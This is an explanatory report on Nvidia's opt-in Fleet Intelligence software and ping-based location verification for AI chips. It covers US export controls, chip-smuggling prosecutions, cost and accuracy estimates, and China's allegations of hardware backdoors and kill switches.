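# Nvidia's Location-Verification Software for AI Chips

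## What did Nvidia build, and why was it under pressure to build it?

Nvidia's location-verification software can estimate which country one of the company's AI chips is in. Data center operators can install it on the servers that hold the chips. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most large AI models. US rules bar the export of the most powerful ones to China without a government license, and a large smuggling trade has developed to evade those rules. By the time Reuters revealed the software on December 9–10, 2025, the White House and members of both parties in Congress were calling for ways to check where exported chips end up.

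### Two accounts of the same software

Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its main facts. In the first version of its report, carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, they said the software could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and that Nvidia had demonstrated it privately in recent months but had not released it. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which would use the GPUs' confidential computing features. These features protect data while a chip is working on it.

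An unnamed Nvidia official said the company wrote the software so that customers could track their chips' computing performance, as companies with large fleets of processors commonly do. The software would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with servers run by Nvidia, about as accurately as other internet services can. It would come first to Blackwell, Nvidia's latest generation at the time, which has more security features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations for attestation (a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it runs). Nvidia was still examining options for the older two.

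In its on-the-record statement, Nvidia described a "customer-installed software agent" that monitors the health, integrity and inventory of a GPU fleet. Reuters quoted nothing from the statement about location.

Reuters first called the feature an "optional software update", then corrected this to a "new software option". The program does nothing until a customer chooses to install it, whereas an update would change software the customer already runs.

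Nvidia gave its own account the same week in a blog post, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, which presented the software as a tool for running data centers well. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on its machines. The agent sends telemetry (operating data such as temperature, power use and errors) to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can see which GPUs are overheating, drawing too much power or starting to fail. Nvidia said it would publish the agent's source code, and that the service could read data from a GPU but not change its settings. It also said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

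The post does not mention smuggling, export controls, China, or the timing method that the official described to Reuters. Its closest reference to location is "compute zones," which are groups of machines that a customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. It sounds like the customer declares the location rather than the software measuring it. The denial of hardware tracking does not contradict Reuters, because Reuters was describing software.

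The Reuters story does not make clear who besides the customer would see the location estimate, whether Nvidia would share it with the US government, or what would happen if a chip turned up in the wrong country. No one quoted in the story explained why a smuggler would install optional software that might expose the smuggling.

### What the export controls forbid

Export controls require a company to get a government license before sending certain goods to listed countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In October 2022, the department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). The US government lifted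 the H20 restriction that July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

The requirement covers servers as well as the chips inside them, and it also applies to reexport. A GPU legally exported from the United States to Malaysia still needs a US license before anyone may send it on to China or Hong Kong. Sending it without one is diversion, which location checks are meant to detect.

The policy was shifting the same week as the Reuters report. President Trump said the government would allow sales of the H200, Nvidia's best Hopper chip, to China and take 25 percent of the proceeds. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Axios (2025) noted in *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* that Trump's announcement coincided with the announcement of a smuggling case involving H200s.

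### How chips reach China

Erich Grunewald, who studies the governance of computing power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

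BIS has few chances to notice smuggling. Its best opportunity to ask questions is the license application, but smugglers can avoid filing one by claiming to buy for an American customer or for one in a country that needs no license. After a shipment leaves, the bureau relies on paperwork and site visits, and it has few officers to make those visits. Nvidia also inspects some sites, though a visit establishes where the equipment is only on that day. Epoch AI cites one broker's order, worth about $120 million, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff.

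Commerce moved to close part of this gap only in November 2026, when it announced that advanced chips would need a license to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). American buyers can also pass chips on. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found in the same month that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Such deals do not by themselves prove smuggling, but they add another owner between the original seller and whoever ends up with the chip.

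### The prosecutions

Reuters's figure of more than $160 million comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that federal prosecutors in Texas made public on December 8, 2025. Two defendants, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in funding came by wire from China. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas, reported that the US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his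 sentencing for February 18, 2026.

Hsu got the chips inside the United States. The Wire China found in the plea agreement that he had arranged to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from the computer maker Lenovo. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified their identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that the company took part in the scheme.

The headline sum overstates the value of the chips that reached China, which prosecutors estimated at about $50 million, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips, based on the plea deal. They were Hopper chips, a generation that Nvidia's software was not going to cover at first.

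The charges against two other men in Operation Gatekeeper are still allegations. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, of obtaining GPUs through straw purchasers. They say his workers replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN," and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, of helping organize inspections of the mislabeled chips and discussing false stories to tell the authorities. Both men were in custody when the Department of Justice announced the charges in December 2025.

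In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the end user, and a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth were diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025, but give no firm figure for the rest.

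Prosecutors allege that the group hid the servers' absence by filling the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, first for Super Micro's auditors and later for the Commerce Department. Before the government inspection, in December 2025, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment, adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the buyer would appear to have enough data center space for its purchases.

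If the allegation is true, it shows that replicas can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers. A replica with no working GPU inside could not have produced the kind of cryptographic proof of identity that location verification depends on.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

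Prosecutors allege the same pattern in several smaller cases. In November 2025 they charged four people in the United States with exporting 400 A100 chips, from the older Ampere generation, through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a real estate deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, over servers worth more than $300 million. Prosecutors allege false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, according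 to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

In another California case, a federal court sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### How much gets through

Court cases cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated that a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing capacity) had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90 percent confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

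Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The researchers collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. They lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. Their central guess is that a quarter of diversion is discovered, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This produced an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

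The other estimate starts from the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of vendors by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors, which gave about 700,000. They then blended the two distributions, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Blending itself raises the median and narrows the range, as they acknowledge, so some of the apparent precision comes from the arithmetic.

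The 282,000 figure also rests mostly on two cases. Half of it comes from the Super Micro case, and most of the rest comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China. The Hsu case, which is behind the figure in the Reuters story, accounts for 1,776 chips, less than 1 percent of the total.

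Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's public position in 2025. On a trip to Taiwan that year, chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer contrasted his statement with the open sale of H100s at a market in Shenzhen and a *Financial Times* investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Hsu pleaded guilty that October, which put at least one instance of diversion beyond dispute.

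### The White House request

The Trump administration had already taken up the idea of checking chips electronically. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies look into using "location verification features," whether already available or still to be developed, to check that advanced AI chips were not in countries of concern. It did not order manufacturers to do anything. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required a mechanism for detecting diversion.

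Beijing summoned Nvidia at the end of July to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. Days later, a senior US official said Washington was discussing "the types of software or physical changes you could make" to chips to track them better, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). By December, Nvidia was demonstrating a software-only product that customers could choose whether to install.

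## How does the software tell where a chip is, and how far can the answer be trusted?

Researchers call the method that the Nvidia official described to Reuters ping-based location verification. A server sends the chip a short message, or "ping," and measures how long the reply takes. Signals need time to travel along a cable, so a chip that replies quickly must be near the server. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, proposed in 2024 that regulators use these delays to catch chip smugglers. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that chipmakers could probably add the feature cheaply and through software alone.

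### Timing a signed reply

A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never sent before. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. The server verifies the signature, which proves that the reply came from that particular chip, and records how long the round trip took.

Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer for the chip. The number has to be new each time so that nobody can record an old reply and send it again.

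The last step converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go out and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100*t* km away. For illustration, suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 km. That rules out China, because the nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and a round trip there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The 400 km circle also covers Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore.

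If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 km, which rules out neither Malaysia nor China. The chip could be in Hainan, or across town on a congested connection. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is little help in locating it. To get fast replies, whoever runs the system needs landmarks close to the data centers where the chips are supposed to be. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the limit for each one.

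IAPS estimated that such methods can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. That is too coarse to find a building but can be enough to tell one country from another. IAPS saw several unresolved issues with locating a chip that could be anywhere, but thought a check for whether a chip is outside a restricted country was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. In a case study of Japan and China, it used real ping data to show how a regulator could do this narrower check by testing an owner's claim about where a chip is.

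GPS is far more precise, to within about 3 to 100 meters. But a GPS device calculates and reports its own position, so the regulator has to trust the report. IAPS noted that faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200, and that satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data center. An internet address identifies a network connection rather than a chip, and the systems that link addresses to places were not designed to withstand cheating. IAPS considered these methods probably good enough for companies that are very worried about being caught, but not for anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

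### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia released its software in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for the owners, operators and tenants of data center GPUs. It works much as the company described in December 2025. According to Nvidia's launch post, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

The agent that customers install collects telemetry on each server, including its GPUs and networking. As Nvidia had promised, it is read-only and its source code is public. Customers can also save sample output on their own machines to see what it collects.

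The service also runs an integrity check, daily or whenever the customer asks for one. This is where attestation comes in:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements with credentials stored on the device.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
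4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

A pass is strong evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but it contains no information about where the GPU is.

Attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Owners of Hopper chips can use the monitoring without attestation, so if someone enrolled H100s or H200s like the ones in the Hsu case, Nvidia would receive data on their temperature and errors but no cryptographic proof of which chips they were. Nvidia added monitoring for the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations in version 1.4, according to its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

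It seems Nvidia could do more with its older Hopper chips than it has chosen to do in this product. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the timed check has already worked on the H100, a Hopper chip. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation to Blackwell and newer chips specifically for "the fleetint use case" (fleetint is the agent program). However, the H100 check was a prototype, which is far from a service that runs on hundreds of thousands of chips.

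### Where the location comes from

The customer is the only source of location data that Nvidia's public documentation explains. According to *Grouping and Tagging*, the customer gives the agent the name of each compute zone, or site, and the agent passes it to the service, where the customer can edit the zone's GPS coordinates. The name is optional when enrolling a server, according to the *Usage* guide. If the customer leaves it out, the *Inventory* page lists the server's zone as "Unassigned." Nvidia describes no step that compares the customer's coordinates with a measurement.

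A few details hint that the software may do more to check location. In version 1.9, Nvidia renamed a data field from "geoLocation" to "location," and separately renamed the field for a compute zone's location. The release notes do not explain how the service fills in the "location" field. Version 1.5 began measuring how long data takes to travel from the agent to Nvidia's servers, but Nvidia says this is for performance monitoring. During enrollment, the agent also receives an address for obtaining a nonce, a single-use number like the one a landmark server sends. Attestation systems use nonces to make sure a reply is fresh, so the address alone is not evidence of a location check.

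*Architecture* lists the steps the agent follows. It finds the components it can monitor, collects data on them, judges their health and publishes the results. None of these steps involves working out a location. A public listing of the agent's code from March 2026 includes packages for attestation, enrollment and data export, but none named for location or timing.

The feature may still exist. The agent builds on gpud, another open-source monitoring program, which could supply some location data. Nvidia could also time the connections to its servers, which would require no special code on the customer's machine.

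The evidence for a timing method still comes from the unnamed official quoted by Reuters, and later coverage adds little. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* repeats the Reuters account. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Software Service Tracks GPU Location* reports that Nvidia confirmed the location technology in a statement. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a check based on communication delays, but they cite the Reuters story and Nvidia's December 2025 blog post, which does not mention timing.

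On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, calling it a tool for verifying the "identity and location" of products. Nvidia has documented a cryptographic check for identity but no equivalent for location.

If Nvidia does use timing, what it can locate depends on whether it times replies from the agent or from the GPU. The agent runs on the server that holds the GPUs, so timing its messages would show roughly where the server is, but Nvidia would still need to establish that a particular GPU was inside it. Timing a fresh reply signed by the GPU would tie the measurement to the chip. It is unclear from the Reuters account which of these Nvidia had built.

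The same gap affects the inventory reports that customers can give to auditors. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to download such a report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature lets an auditor confirm that Nvidia issued the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a location the customer typed in is correct.

### What outside researchers recommend

The most detailed outside assessment of location verification is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found ping-based verification and physical inspections the most feasible. They judged the ping-based method more robust than other ways of geolocating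 a chip, and than video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory management tools. They also found it more cost-effective than physical inspections and easier to scale.

Based on Nvidia's documentation, Fleet Intelligence resembles an inventory management tool with attestation added, so CSET's favorable findings on ping-based verification may not apply to it.

CSET recommends a centralized ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. It expects this to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it also warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that limit its overall value and have received too little attention.

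Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic. They rate the method's effectiveness as high and its intrusiveness as low, and say it could be in place in about a year. They also describe it as novel, meaning nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. They rate two other measures as equally effective but more intrusive: on-site inspections, and requests that owners send in randomly chosen chips at short notice.

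The published cost estimates look further apart than they are:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Under $1 million | Setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Under $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Firmware development, plus a network of landmark servers for use at scale |
| CSET | "Feasible but non-trivial" | Deploying location verification to help enforce export controls |

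Avellar and Grunewald take both of their figures from the 2024 IAPS paper, so those figures are not an independent check on it. The estimates probably differ because they assume networks of different sizes. A few landmarks might be enough to test whether chips are outside a restricted country, while a dense worldwide network costs more to run. CSET's preferred system would also need servers to handle reports and inspectors to follow up on them, and the other estimates do not include inspectors.

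By the highest of these figures, running the landmark network for a year would cost $12.5 million. That is about a fortieth of the $510 million in servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted within a few weeks. The case for the system depends less on its cost than on how many diverted chips it would reveal, which nobody has measured.

The researchers also disagree about who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald give the job to chipmakers, and Reuters's source said that Nvidia would run them. CSET recommends a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would have such a conflict, since it would be collecting evidence against its own customers.

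A third party might still depend on Nvidia for part of the check. Intel offers a service that verifies attestation from Nvidia GPUs, and customers can run the verification software themselves. But as Intel explains in *GPU Attestation*, that software gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

CSET would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own verification method at first, so that the industry can test several before the bureau decides whether to mandate one.

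### What a location check misses

A chip can answer a ping only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this prevents the software from locating chips during shipping and storage. This gap is serious because a smuggler's shell company may never switch the chips on in the country named in the paperwork. The landmark server would then never receive a response from them, so it would not detect their move to China.

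A missing report is informative only if someone knows which chips should be reporting, from where and by what date. IAPS wants a central registry of chips for this reason, as do Avellar and Grunewald. Without one, a chip that never enrolls looks the same as a chip that nobody expected to enroll.

Chips can also stop reporting for ordinary reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year without any smuggling. Networks also fail, and operators shut down machines for maintenance. Nvidia's *Usage* guide includes a command that stops a server from reporting, for customers who are retiring the machine, switching to another service or fixing a fault.

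Fleet Intelligence shows when each agent last checked in. Customers can choose to have the service remove machines that have been offline for a set period, but removed machines still appear in inventory reports. An auditor could therefore see that a server had stopped reporting, but would have to ask the customer why.

IAPS suggested watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual response time, since someone may have moved it, but acknowledged that a change in the data center's connection could have the same effect. A capable adversary can also distort the readings, although IAPS expected a central registry to make this impractical on a large scale for most groups other than governments.

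*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. That objection is weaker against occasional timed checks, which require far less and which CSET considers feasible. The article's other objection is harder to answer. Even a perfectly accurate location would not show whether a GPU in Singapore is running cloud services for an American company or is part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

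A location check can produce leads that, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, would help the bureau direct its limited resources toward suspicious activity. Avellar and Grunewald would use timed checks first, then send inspectors or ask for a live video tour if something looked wrong. They suggest that inspectors confirm serial numbers by having a powered-on chip attest to its identity, a test that the replicas alleged in the Super Micro case would have failed.

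By then the missing chips may already be in China. The bureau can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller, and the Justice Department can bring charges and seek extradition, but neither can retrieve the chips itself.

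## Is a location check a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. Software does not fit that definition if the owner knowingly installs it and it sends out readings without accepting commands. But in July 2025, more than four months before the Reuters report, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia about remote shutdown as well as tracking. Much of the later argument has treated tracking and shutdown as one issue.

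### What China alleged

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies to be "already mature." Under the Chinese laws the CAC cited, a summons is a demand for an explanation and is not normally a penalty.

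The CAC did not name the experts, describe a test or say where in the chip a backdoor might be. English versions of its statement also differ on what the experts had revealed. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes a version in which the chips already "have location tracking." Geopolitechs and China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) both refer to mature technologies, which is a weaker claim because a technology can be ready for use without being in the H20. The regulator may have had in mind American policy papers like the one IAPS published in 2024, but IAPS proposed that chipmakers build such a feature and had not found one in a chip.

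The announcement contained so little detail that Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, was skeptical that Nvidia had built in a deliberate backdoor, according to a quotation a reader posted under Schneier's article. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons but spoke only of what would follow "if" the risks were real.

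The accusation grew stronger in August, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The account also called the H20 outdated and bad for the environment, and told consumers they were free not to buy it, as The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) reported.

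By then the authorities had been sending companies notices for several weeks to discourage them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Later that month Jensen Huang said China had asked Nvidia about backdoors and the company had made it very clear that the H20 had none, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service.

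Beijing probably had other motives besides security. Geopolitechs describes the American plans for location checks as the CAC's key reason for acting. But it also reports that Chinese opinion had turned against the H20 after US officials publicly called it an inferior chip whose sale would help hold back Huawei. A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips has a reason to warn them about foreign ones, whether or not those contain backdoors.

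When the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20, it did not open a formal cybersecurity review, which is a stronger measure. It had opened one into the US memory maker Micron in 2023 and failed the company within two months, which forced some operators of critical infrastructure to drop Micron's products.

### What happened with the H200

After President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, Beijing had to choose whether to let in a more powerful Nvidia chip. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

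In August, China began approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had US permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. By mid-November it was no longer shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

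These approvals suggest that Beijing does not firmly believe Nvidia can switch off its chips from abroad, since a government convinced of that would be unlikely to let two of its largest technology companies depend on them. However, the H200 is a different chip from the H20, and Beijing's strongest advice in 2025 had concerned government work, so a small, closely managed import program could still reflect some worry about security. It could also reflect a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers, which by James's account had already cornered the domestic market.

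In November 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought H200s despite US controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she did not know of the case and accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Mao's complaint was about the export controls rather than the safety of the chips.

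### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them," according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

Nvidia made its case at greater length that August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company was responding to Washington at least as much as to Beijing, since it was arguing against the "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to require kill switches in GPUs. It said that any built-in way to disable a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit.

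Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications but used key escrow, which let the government obtain the keys and read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

The Clipper comparison works better against a kill switch than against a location check. Clipper's escrowed keys could decrypt people's communications, whereas a ping reveals only roughly where a chip is, and someone who stole the ping records could not use them to read or stop anything running on the chips. The point about confidence also applies to location checks, because buyers may distrust even a harmless function if a foreign government has mandated it.

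Nvidia then distinguished between optional software that the user controls, which it supports, and controls hardwired into the chip, which it opposes. The software that Reuters revealed four months later is the kind Nvidia supports, since customers choose whether to install it and can stop it from reporting. Nvidia also stressed that its servers cannot write data back to the chips, according to Chinascope's *CNA*, a summary of a Taiwanese news agency report.

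The distinction between software and hardware is less clear than the post suggests, though, because attestation depends on credentials stored in the chip. Those credentials do not give anyone access to the chip, but a customer cannot remove them.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). This requirement makes it harder to call the software optional. Those companies will still know that the software is there, but they can no longer refuse it without defying Nvidia.

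Nvidia has not announced any plan to give the tool control over the chips. A report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), cautioned readers not to mistake it for a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system.

### Four different functions

The dispute runs together four functions that work in different ways:

- **Reporting a location** requires the chip, or the server that holds it, to send out an answer.
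- **Reading a customer's data** requires access to the memory or storage that holds the customer's models and files.
- **Disabling a chip remotely** requires a way in. Someone has to send a command, and the chip's firmware has to obey it.
- **Restricting a chip by place** requires no command at the time. The chip checks a condition, such as whether it holds a current license for its location, and slows down or stops if the check fails.

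A reader commenting on Schneier's article explained why the last two differ in practice. A shutdown command cannot reach a chip on an isolated network. To stop such a chip, a designer would have to make it depend on regular "stay alive" messages, and the owner would easily notice that.

| Function | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | Yes, though Nvidia documents only locations that the customer enters | Required |
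| Reading a customer's data | No. It collects data about the machines | Not required |
| Disabling a chip remotely | No. The agent is read-only | Not required, but the bill ordered a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips |
| Restricting a chip by place | No | Not required, but the same study could cover it |

The answers for Fleet Intelligence are based on Nvidia's documentation and the agent's public code. Outsiders can use that code to check what the agent does, but it does not cover Nvidia's servers or the GPU's firmware. Nvidia writes the firmware, so buyers have to trust that it contains no hidden controls. This was true before anyone proposed location checks, and it would be true with any other chipmaker.

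Machine data can also be sensitive, because figures on GPU and network use would show how busy a customer's data center is, and perhaps when a large training run began. In its launch post, NVIDIA said it would gather anonymous data on faults across all installations to help predict failures.

### The wider debate over on-chip governance

Location verification is a simple form of on-chip governance, which uses functions built into AI chips to check or enforce rules about where or how people use them. Its supporters argue that a coarse location reveals very little. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify a metropolitan area but not a building.

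That argument holds for the ping itself but is weaker for the system around it, which might include a registry of every chip's owner and approved site. The coordinates that customers can enter in Fleet Intelligence may already be far more precise than a ping. Anyone who obtained such records for a whole country would have a fairly good map of its AI capacity, so who holds the records matters more than how precisely a ping measures location.

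Supporters also expect location checks to lead to more exports, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise consider too risky. A commentator quoted by Vietnam Star suggested that companies could use Nvidia's software to prove to regulators that their GPUs had stayed in approved places. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction about how officials would behave, and the early signs are not encouraging. Fleet Intelligence was already available when the Commerce Department announced new license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries in November 2026.

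Location checks might one day help verify international agreements on AI. Countries that agreed to limit the training of very powerful models would need to know where large numbers of chips were and what those chips were computing. Finding out what they were computing would take much more intrusive checks. China's response to the H20 suggests that it would not accept a system run by an American company or agency. It might be more willing to accept a jointly run system, but there is no evidence yet either way.

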